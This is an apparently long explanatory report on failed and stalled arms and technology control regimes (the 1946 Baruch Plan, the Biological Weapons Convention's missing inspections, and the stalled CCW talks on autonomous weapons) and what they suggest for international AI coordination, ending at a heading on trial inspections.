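# Lessons from failed and stalled international technology regimes for AI coordination

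## What an international technology regime is and how one can fail

An international technology regime is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which states jointly limit or manage a technology. Some regimes rest on a treaty with inspectors and a secretariat, while others are little more than a shared understanding of what governments refrain from doing. Since 1946, states have tried to build regimes for atomic energy, biological weapons, missiles, landmines, state hacking and weapons that select their own targets. Several of these attempts never produced the agreement their sponsors wanted, and some agreements that entered into force had no means of checking compliance or ended when a party withdrew. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on this record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for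 AI from the nuclear domain.

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) provides the standard definition in political science, which is that a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area. A regime can survive changes to its rules and procedures, but it ends once states give up its principles. For example, spies who bug an embassy weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but they don't challenge its principle because they work in secret. The groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval attacked the principle. Arms agreements show the same difference between a party that cheats secretly and one that announces that the limits no longer apply to it.

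States have a reason to accept limits when acting separately leaves them all worse off. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two rivals does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both arm than if neither does. An agreement can prevent this if each trusts the other to keep it. It cannot help when each side cares only about its lead over the other, because any gain to one is then a loss to the other. Security issues are closer to this situation than most economic issues are, and Krasner cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on how few security regimes there are.

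Some commitments within a regime are legally binding and others are not. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Parties must perform it in good faith. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a country that can build the technology remains free to build it if it doesn't join. Diplomats use "norm" to mean an agreed standard of conduct that is not legally binding, though Krasner's broader use of the word includes legal obligations. Governments that would refuse a treaty can sometimes accept a norm, but a state that ignores a norm has broken no law. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treaties will not be achievable for many AI questions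 in the short and medium term, and progress will depend at first on non-binding declarations.

### The working parts of an agreement

Negotiators have to decide which objects or activities an agreement covers and how to word that scope. This is hardest for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, or harmless and harmful ones. A limit on fermentation tanks or computer chips affects ordinary industry, unlike a limit on long-range missiles. Hatz reports Hickey's argument, drawn from a missile treaty, that future verification of AI agreements depends on making permitted systems technically distinguishable from restricted ones.

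They also need a rule for making decisions. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in drafting a text must by default consent to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some disarmament bodies work by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting. This gives powerful states a reason to attend, and it lets the most reluctant state determine how fast the body moves. Voting stops a single state from blocking a treaty, but each government still decides whether to join, and the outvoted powers may well stay out.

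Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Methods range from satellite photographs and data exchanges to inspectors inside factories. More intrusive methods make violations easier to detect, but they also expose more information that governments want to keep secret for reasons unrelated to cheating.

Detecting a violation helps only if consequences follow, and the legal remedies are modest. They release the injured party from its obligations but do nothing to stop the violator. When one party to a two-sided treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one where a breach radically changes everyone's position, as most disarmament treaties are.

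The greater fear is breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement to gain a decisive lead. The other parties rely on the response window, which is the time they have to act between detecting a breakout and falling behind. Suppose a cheater needs 24 months to build a decisive lead and inspectors notice after six. The window is then 18 months, and if the rivals can restart their own programmes within 12, cheating gains little. If the technology speeds up so that the same lead takes eight months, and inspectors still notice after six, the window shrinks to two months, which is too short for the rivals to restart.

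A party can also leave lawfully by giving notice, which allows the other parties time to respond. Arms treaties commonly contain a withdrawal clause, often with three or six months' notice. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it requires at least twelve months' notice.

### Where states negotiate

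Every member of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly. The United Nations Charter allows the Assembly to discuss disarmament and recommend principles for it, but not to oblige anyone to disarm. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament. Its sessions begin with a general debate, move to thematic discussions and end with action on drafts, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)* page.

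The UN General Assembly's First Committee produces 40 to 50 resolutions a year, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows its meetings. These resolutions go back to the Assembly's first, in 1946, which called for the elimination of atomic weapons from national arsenals. The 2025 session produced more than 60 resolutions and decisions. One was a new text on the risks of AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

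The UN Security Council can bind member states, which agree in the Charter to carry out its decisions. Article 26 also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. But a decision of substance needs nine of fifteen votes and the concurrence of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so any of the five can veto a measure, including one responding to its own breach. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

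The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus. They hand detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a type of negotiating group that the UN or the parties to a treaty can set up. Despite the name, its members represent states. Since 2013 the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The need for consensus matters a good deal here. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A month later, the CCW's parties could not agree to open treaty negotiations.

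Where international bodies overlap, governments can go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the result they want. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no overall authority, and warns that this gives dissatisfied states more room to forum shop or found rival bodies. Supporters of strict rules can also forum shop, as they did when they took negotiations on landmines outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and secured the 1997 ban.

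### Four outcomes and five questions

Some proposals never become agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials of atomic energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One explanation, which Hatz takes from Boudreaux and colleagues, is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

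Other negotiations stall, which is hard to tell from slow progress while it is happening. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers in November 2026 kept the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons from authorising treaty talks, after more than ten years of discussion. The parties gave their group of governmental experts another two years to work out a text and left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", but the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described efforts to set rules as having run aground, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

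States can also adopt a ban without a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but created no inspectorate. States can also abandon an agreement that once worked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles under on-site inspection, but it ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a breach.

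Cases as different as these become comparable when one puts the same questions to each:

1. What did the sponsors propose, and what would each side have given up?
2. Who could block it, and under which rule?
3. What could the parties check?
4. What followed a breach, or would have followed one?
5. What took the regime's place?

The answers depend on one another. If a plan requires one rival to give up much more than the other, that rival has a strong reason to veto it. If nobody can check compliance with a ban, nobody can establish a breach, so the fourth question has no answer. The fifth question is easy to forget, but it matters because a blocked negotiation may lead to a treaty elsewhere, a norm, or an unregulated race, and these are very different failures.

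### What coordination on AI could mean

"AI coordination" covers arrangements that place very different demands on governments. One of the least demanding is an incident hotline, which governments use to warn each other of a serious accident or an AI system that is behaving dangerously. A hotline limits nothing, so there is little to cheat on. Its weak point is disuse, since a government may not answer in a crisis or may cut the line in protest. Sharing scientific assessments or safety techniques is more demanding because it can reveal what a country's laboratories are able to do. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, in which the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

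Common standards for testing and use are mostly norms, and governments readily agree to them. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, got 193 member states to agree to a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The risk is that states adopt such standards without changing what they do.

Limits on military use would, for instance, restrict autonomous weapons or keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. States that expect to gain from a weapon have reason to block such limits. Compliance is also hard to verify, because a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. According to Hatz's summary, Scharre and Lamberth would limit specific capabilities where a limit is both mutually desirable and technically feasible, which includes being verifiable.

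The most far-reaching proposals would limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many work through compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so several proposals would control them somewhat as the nuclear regime controls uranium. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" scheme, participating states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits widely and jointly deny essential inputs to outsiders. Other proposals would cap or pause the training of models above some threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that international control comparable in scope to the Baruch Plan may be necessary.

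An agreement to limit AI development could fail in nearly all the ways earlier regimes have. States outside the leading group may see it as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage, as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, a risk that has no close nuclear parallel and could undercut controls on hardware. If progress is fast, governments have less time to respond to a violation, and breaking the agreement is more tempting. Failure can also do more harm than the loss of a hotline, which leaves governments roughly where they were. If one party secretly breaks a development limit, the party that complies can fall permanently behind.

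### The limits of learning from failures

The evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of cases over eighty years, and these are not independent because Washington and Moscow play a leading part in most of them. A pattern in how those two governments behave could easily be mistaken for a general rule of arms control. Hatz collects similar warnings from the nuclear literature. Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that they are working from a single case and a possibly biased record.

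Choosing cases because they failed introduces another bias. Even if every failed negotiation had used a consensus rule, the rule might not have caused the failures, because successful negotiations may have used it too. Only a comparison with agreements that worked can settle this. Failure may also need no special explanation. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, started from the idea that conflict may be the normal condition of world politics, in which case cooperation is what needs explaining.

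AI also differs from the older technologies. It has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced a common view of its dangers. Critics conclude that nuclear comparisons are misleading. Hatz replies that it is useful to learn why a method that worked for warheads would not work for software. That is a fair defense of using past regimes as warnings about what to avoid, but it gives less support for copying an institution.

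People also disagree about whether the failures did any harm. Susan Strange, the sceptic in Krasner's account, held that regimes are "only too easily upset" when power or interests shift. If she was right, a treaty collapses because of changes that would have altered states' behaviour anyway. Some governments regard particular failures as sound decisions. At the CCW in 2026, Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to prohibitions, so neither had reason to regret the lack of a treaty mandate. A treaty can even be worse than none if it constrains the states that comply but not those that cheat. Part of this dispute can be tested. On Strange's view, states should behave much the same before and after a regime ends. Where their conduct changes sharply, the regime probably affected it, though power and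 interests have often shifted in the same years.

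## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 to 1949

The first attempt after the Second World War to put a dangerous technology under international control concerned the atomic bomb, and it ended without an agreement. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology in stages to an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Both governments continued their weapons programmes during the talks, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

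### Reasoning from the physics

The American proposal began as a technical study. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a government committee that asked five consultants how international control might work. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had run a public power authority, and three others were industrial executives. The fifth, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and he led the drafting of their report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is what historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

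The consultants unanimously rejected the remedy most people had in mind, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, and many of the steps that turn ore into reactor fuel are also steps toward a weapon. A country could therefore keep its promise for years while owning nearly everything a bomb requires, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank. The consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. They also expected inspectors who did no research to fall behind and be unable to search for factories that used principles they didn't know about.

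The consultants were hopeful because a bomb could be made only from particular raw materials. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both occur only under special geological conditions, so whoever controlled the mines would control every route to a bomb. The consultants wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be released from clay or iron.

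The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity the report classed as dangerous, which meant mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research and some power generation. Inspectors would not have to prove that a lawful mine served an unlawful purpose, as they would under a simple ban, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would itself be a violation. The proposal was designed to give other countries early warning of violations and a long time to respond.

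The authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", since the authority was not expected to defend its plants against the country where they stood. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have similar plants within their own borders.

A technical weak point of the plan was its reliance on "denatured" fuel, which contained another isotope that made it unsuitable for bombs. The plan counted many power reactors as safe because they would burn this fuel. Within two weeks of publication, a State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), acknowledged that people were questioning this claim, and Leslie Groves, the army general who had run the bomb project, convened scientists to assess it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe,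 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about later technologies, experience has not borne the idea out. The consultants had warned that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort, and that the line between safe and dangerous would move. But without denaturing, much of the power industry they meant to leave in national hands would have been dangerous by their own definition.

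Barnard and colleagues also left the timetable open. The authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives, but the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They reasoned that the order of the steps might determine whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once in place, so they left the order to the diplomats.

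### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. The version he presented to the Commission on 14 June 1946 promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the earlier report had deliberately avoided enforcement and the veto, whereas Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, with no veto to protect violators. He also gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining, and made surveying Soviet raw materials one of the first steps. Under the plan, as described by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other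 state could build a bomb.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons outright. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | International authority runs them all, including mines | International authority, with private firms in mining and refining | States keep them, subject to a ban on weapons |
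| American bombs | Washington gives them up at a stage for negotiators to set | Washington gives them up once controls work | Washington destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Penalties | No provision | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each state's own laws |
| Security Council veto | No position | Does not apply | Applies |

Baruch made the veto his main issue, although several Americans told him it hardly mattered. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that the other parties would then be free to respond, even by declaring war. This argument is convincing for a flagrant breach by a great power, but less so for the authority's ordinary business, where a majority would decide what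 counted as a breach. The Soviet government expected the United States and its allies to command that majority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any such organisation would in reality probably be American.

On 30 December 1946 (some accounts give the 31st) the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, but Moscow had a veto there, so it went no further. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947. By then the plan was already "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, though token debate continued into 1948. Oppenheimer gave up in 1947 and asked Baruch's successor to withdraw the United States from the talks. The Soviet position on sequence hardly changed.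 A November 1948 directive to the Soviet delegation, listed in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, dismissed quotas on atomic production as useless without an accompanying prohibition.

### The sequencing problem

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but each wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Wallace told Truman that the American plan was like a card game in which Moscow's only two cards were Washington's ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium deposits. Moscow would have to show both before Washington decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could leave after the early stages having given up very little.

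A worked example makes the difficulty clearer. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what these outcomes were worth to either government. Suppose that secure international control is worth 10 to Moscow, a bomb of its own is worth 6, and being open to inspection while the United States keeps its bombs is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability, in Moscow's judgement, that Washington will disarm at the end. Then:

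- accepting the plan is worth 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*;
- refusing it and building a bomb is worth 6;
- Moscow accepts only if 10*p* > 6, so *p* must be above 0.6.

Under Gromyko's proposal, Washington would move first. Suppose secure control is worth 10 to Washington, keeping its lead is worth 7, and destroying its bombs while Moscow builds one in secret is worth 0. If Moscow keeps the ban with probability *q*, accepting is worth 10*q* to Washington, so it accepts only if *q* is above 0.7. In 1946 neither government trusted the other that much.

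The example also shows why proposing a plan was poor evidence that a government wanted it to succeed. If Baruch's plan had broken down halfway, Washington would have kept its bombs and gained a survey of Soviet uranium. That outcome would be worth, say, 8 to Washington, compared with the 7 it already had, so it could gain by starting the process even if it was sure the process would fail. Gromyko's order of steps gave Moscow the same advantage.

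Smaller, reciprocal steps would have helped. Suppose Washington surrendered part of its stockpile when the survey began, so that a breakdown left Moscow with a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Moscow's condition becomes 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 6, and the trust Moscow needs falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. Washington would now be taking a risk, and if a breakdown left it with a payoff of 5, it would need *q* to be above 0.4. Both sides would still need some trust, but much less than either needed to go first alone.

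Inspection could also harm the inspected side, because a list of its atomic plants would show an enemy what to bomb. An American war plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities for atomic attack. If Moscow valued inspection by a United States that kept its bombs at −5, the original threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.73. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have told Washington enough without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

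This assumes that Moscow preferred secure control to a bomb. If Stalin valued his own bomb at 10 or more, no degree of trust or timetable would have persuaded him to accept control.

### Was either side sincere?

The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but the people with the power to carry it out may not have. Historians now think that Baruch was only weakly committed to international control, if at all. He and his advisers regarded their version as the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a softer one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades if negotiations failed. A harsher reading, which Zaidi and Dafoe take from the historian Shane Maddock, is that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to have a proposal drawn up, but he lost interest by the middle of the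 year as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. These accounts can be reconciled, since a government can offer the most it is willing to risk and still expect to use the offer against a rival that refuses it.

The best evidence on the Soviet side is a set of cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. Holloway concludes that the cables do not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable, although the exchange could be read as a move towards the Americans. He also concludes that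 a coherent alternative helped Moscow deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years after the talks that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. Gromyko also thought Stalin knew that Truman meant to keep the American ones. The remark is consistent with two explanations, though people often cite it as proof that the talks were hopeless. Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever Washington did, or he may have wanted it because he thought the United States would almost certainly not disarm. Better terms could have changed his decision only in the second case. His conduct fits the first explanation somewhat better, since he began the crash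 programme ten months before Baruch spoke and firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. But this judgement rests on limited scholarship, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy.

If the first explanation is right, the failure did little harm, because no agreement was possible. Some Americans thought it was for the best. With their army demobilising and Soviet troops in Europe, they saw the bomb as a deterrent they could not give up without strong controls. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a signed agreement might soon have broken down. But an arms race followed. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. In 1972, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* introduced the episode as a serious attempt whose failure could offer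 lessons to the negotiators of the next arms treaty.

### Secrecy, spies and domestic politics

Secrecy led Washington to overvalue its lead in atomic weapons. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he could not discuss, so few people could challenge him. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and their estimate was much closer. The error mattered because a twenty-year lead is worth more than a four-year one. In the worked example, reducing the value of Washington's lead from 7 to 4 reduces the trust it needs from 0.7 to 0.4.

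Officials were just as badly informed about their own arsenal. One 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. American negotiators were defending an advantage that was smaller than they believed and would end sooner.

News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, weeks before the consultants finished, and reduced support for sharing anything with Moscow. Soviet intelligence was in fact receiving secrets from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the bomb project. A separate Wilson Center paper describes how Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, framed the requests for technical information and evaluated what came back. Espionage also made cooperation less valuable to Moscow, which was already obtaining some of what an agreement would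 have given it. American openness had the same effect. Groves approved an official history of the project to justify its cost and to mark what scientists could discuss, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

American policymakers faced conflicting domestic pressures. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although about 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it. Congress was also fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. The historian Barton Bernstein found that American scientists, the strongest lobby for international control, spent far more effort on that fight in 1946 than on analysing the international plans. Truman picked Baruch largely to satisfy Congress and soon regretted it. Stalin faced no comparable pressures and seems to have made the decisions on atomic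 diplomacy himself, which left his diplomats little room to explore a compromise.

### Which lessons depend on 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine main lessons. Radical proposals can win serious support after a shock, and their supporters have very different motives. Hard-headed defenders of national power may join the coalition and be essential to it, but they leave easily. Secrecy, public opinion and technical experts all shape the outcome, and governments mostly muddle through. Workable control is hard to agree on, and even trying is risky.

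Some of this depended on the American atomic monopoly. Baruch could back international control at little risk because the United States would still be ahead if the talks failed. The monopoly also made the plan's stages lopsided, because the United States had bombs to surrender and the Soviet Union had only information. Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that preventive war received some consideration in these years. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Such threats are far less plausible between equals, and Zaidi and Dafoe list military parity among the few changes that might have made a bargain possible.

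Other parts depended on Stalin. Vladislav Zubok, a historian they cite, speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. But resistance to inspection was not unique to him. The American consultants predicted that intrusive inspectors would "probably be as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". The history of aviation suggests that governments can be reluctant to hand over a military technology even when no country monopolises it and Stalin is not the obstacle. Zaidi's book on both cases, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, is reviewed in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay in international law. Plans for an international air force peaked during the Second World War, and the Soviet delegation itself raised the idea in 1944, but governments settled for promising national contingents to the Security Council.

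The lessons about secrecy, experts and muddled policy describe how governments behave under pressure, so they aren't specific to 1946. They are also the hardest to use, because Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control when the two governments' interests were so far apart. Zaidi and Dafoe's advice to build broad coalitions and give experts a central role may still be good, but it must rest on evidence from elsewhere.

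### A "Baruch Plan for AI"

Several people now want to revive the idea for artificial intelligence. In a fundraising appeal, Rufo Guerreschi, who founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024, argues that a safe system from one laboratory protects nobody unless every leading laboratory must meet the same standard. He also argues that a treaty signed by a hundred countries fails if the United States and China stay out. He wants those two governments to lead a treaty to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and reduce the concentration of power. He expects a better method of treaty-making to succeed where the original plan failed. He quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is not a member of the coalition, as calling the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore".

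Critics reply that the Baruch Plan itself shows why such plans fail. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI controls, accepts that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity, and recommends making the transfer politically easier. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare the plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they argue became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They consider a similar bargain on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

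The best evidence for partial measures is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the much weaker body that eventually took the plan's place. Governments founded it in 1957, after the United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The agency's inspectors check civilian nuclear materials, but states keep their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants. The consultants of 1946 had judged that inspection on those terms was hopeless as the only safeguard. The agency has nonetheless lasted for almost seventy years, which suggests that they underrated what inspectors could do. But its task has been much smaller than the plan's, because it was never meant to disarm the countries that already had bombs. Its survival is therefore weak evidence on whether inspection could support a complete ban.

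No country has a monopoly on advanced AI, so the first steps of an AI version could be more even than in 1946, and neither side would have to give up an advantage that the other wholly lacked. But the consultants' plan was workable in theory because nobody could make a bomb without uranium and because they could separate most dangerous activities from safe ones. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and the same chips run both harmless and dangerous systems. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops conferring an advantage. If governments believe that, each will value going ahead alone more highly and need more trust in the other before it agrees to stop.

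## The biological weapons ban and its missing inspections, 1972 to 2026

States failed to agree on how to control atomic energy, but they agreed to ban biological weapons within a few years of starting serious talks, largely because they left out inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to The Washington Times (2025). Its parties have spent more than thirty years trying to add a way to check compliance. They came closest in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that most of the other governments in the talks supported.

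Under the ban, a state may hold germs, toxins and related equipment only for permitted purposes, such as medicine, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports from the meetings in Geneva, explains this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion. The rule keeps the ban up to date because it covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet. It also makes checking difficult, because an inspector who finds anthrax bacteria beside a fermenter still has to work out what they are for.

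### Why the ban had no inspectors

President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up American biological weapons in 1969. The ban that followed in 1972 had no compliance measures, and Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that this weakness became evident almost immediately, as people saw what biotechnology might do for weapons. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) write in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that the convention doesn't mention production plants because the United States had promised to get rid of its biological weapons before the negotiations, and no other government acknowledged having any. The convention gives each party nine months to destroy its weapons or divert them to peaceful use.

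The Soviet Union still refused to admit foreign inspectors, as it had in 1946, so insisting on inspections would probably have meant no treaty. Western governments also thought germ weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use in battle, so they expected a country to gain little by cheating and saw little need to detect it.

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsoring governments, expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. US officials suspected a leak from the plant, but under the convention they could only request consultations or complain to the Security Council, where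 the Soviet Union had a veto. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The lack of inspectors let a strong suspicion go unresolved for thirteen years, though it did not cause this programme. It is less clear whether inspectors would have settled the matter. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, a defector had already told the British what to look for. The experts left convinced that the sites had done weapons work, though their hosts denied it. Routine inspectors without that information would have seen what looked like a large pharmaceutical industry.

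### From voluntary reports to a draft protocol

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information on their laboratories as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they extended the scheme. Many governments sent incomplete reports or none. The parties therefore asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study ways of verifying the ban. Between 1992 and 1994 the group assessed 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to continuous monitoring inside plants, and concluded that some could be useful, especially in combination.

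A special conference in September 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the group began work in 1995. The United States supplied much of the group's mandate. The US proposal called for mandatory measures, including short-notice on-site measures, and would have opened commercial, academic and government sites to investigation.

The protocol had three main parts, which Pearson and colleagues compare with what the convention offers by itself:

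| | Under the draft protocol | Under the convention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Mandatory reports on the most relevant sites, such as biodefence facilities and high-containment laboratories | Voluntary reports of uneven quality |
| Visits | Visits to randomly selected declared sites, and further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration | None |
| Investigations | Teams sent to examine alleged use, suspicious outbreaks or a suspect facility | Consultations, a complaint to the Security Council, or a UN inquiry into alleged use if the country concerned invites one |

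A new international organisation would have run the system. A simple majority of its 51-state executive council, or 26 governments, could have blocked an investigation.

Zelicoff, an American delegate until 1999 who became a fierce critic of the result, describes the negotiators' conflicting aims in *An Impractical Protocol*. Iran, India and Pakistan led a group of non-aligned states that wanted Western governments to drop their export controls on biological equipment. Debates on trade and technical cooperation took as much time as those on preventing the spread of weapons. Russia wanted precise definitions of a biological weapon and limits on the quantity of each agent a state could hold. Quantity limits make little sense for organisms that multiply, and Zelicoff suspected Moscow of trying to excuse past violations. Britain, Germany and Sweden thought the right measures could verify the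 ban, but the American delegation doubted it.

By 2001 the negotiating text was 343 pages long and full of brackets around disputed words. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

### Trial inspections

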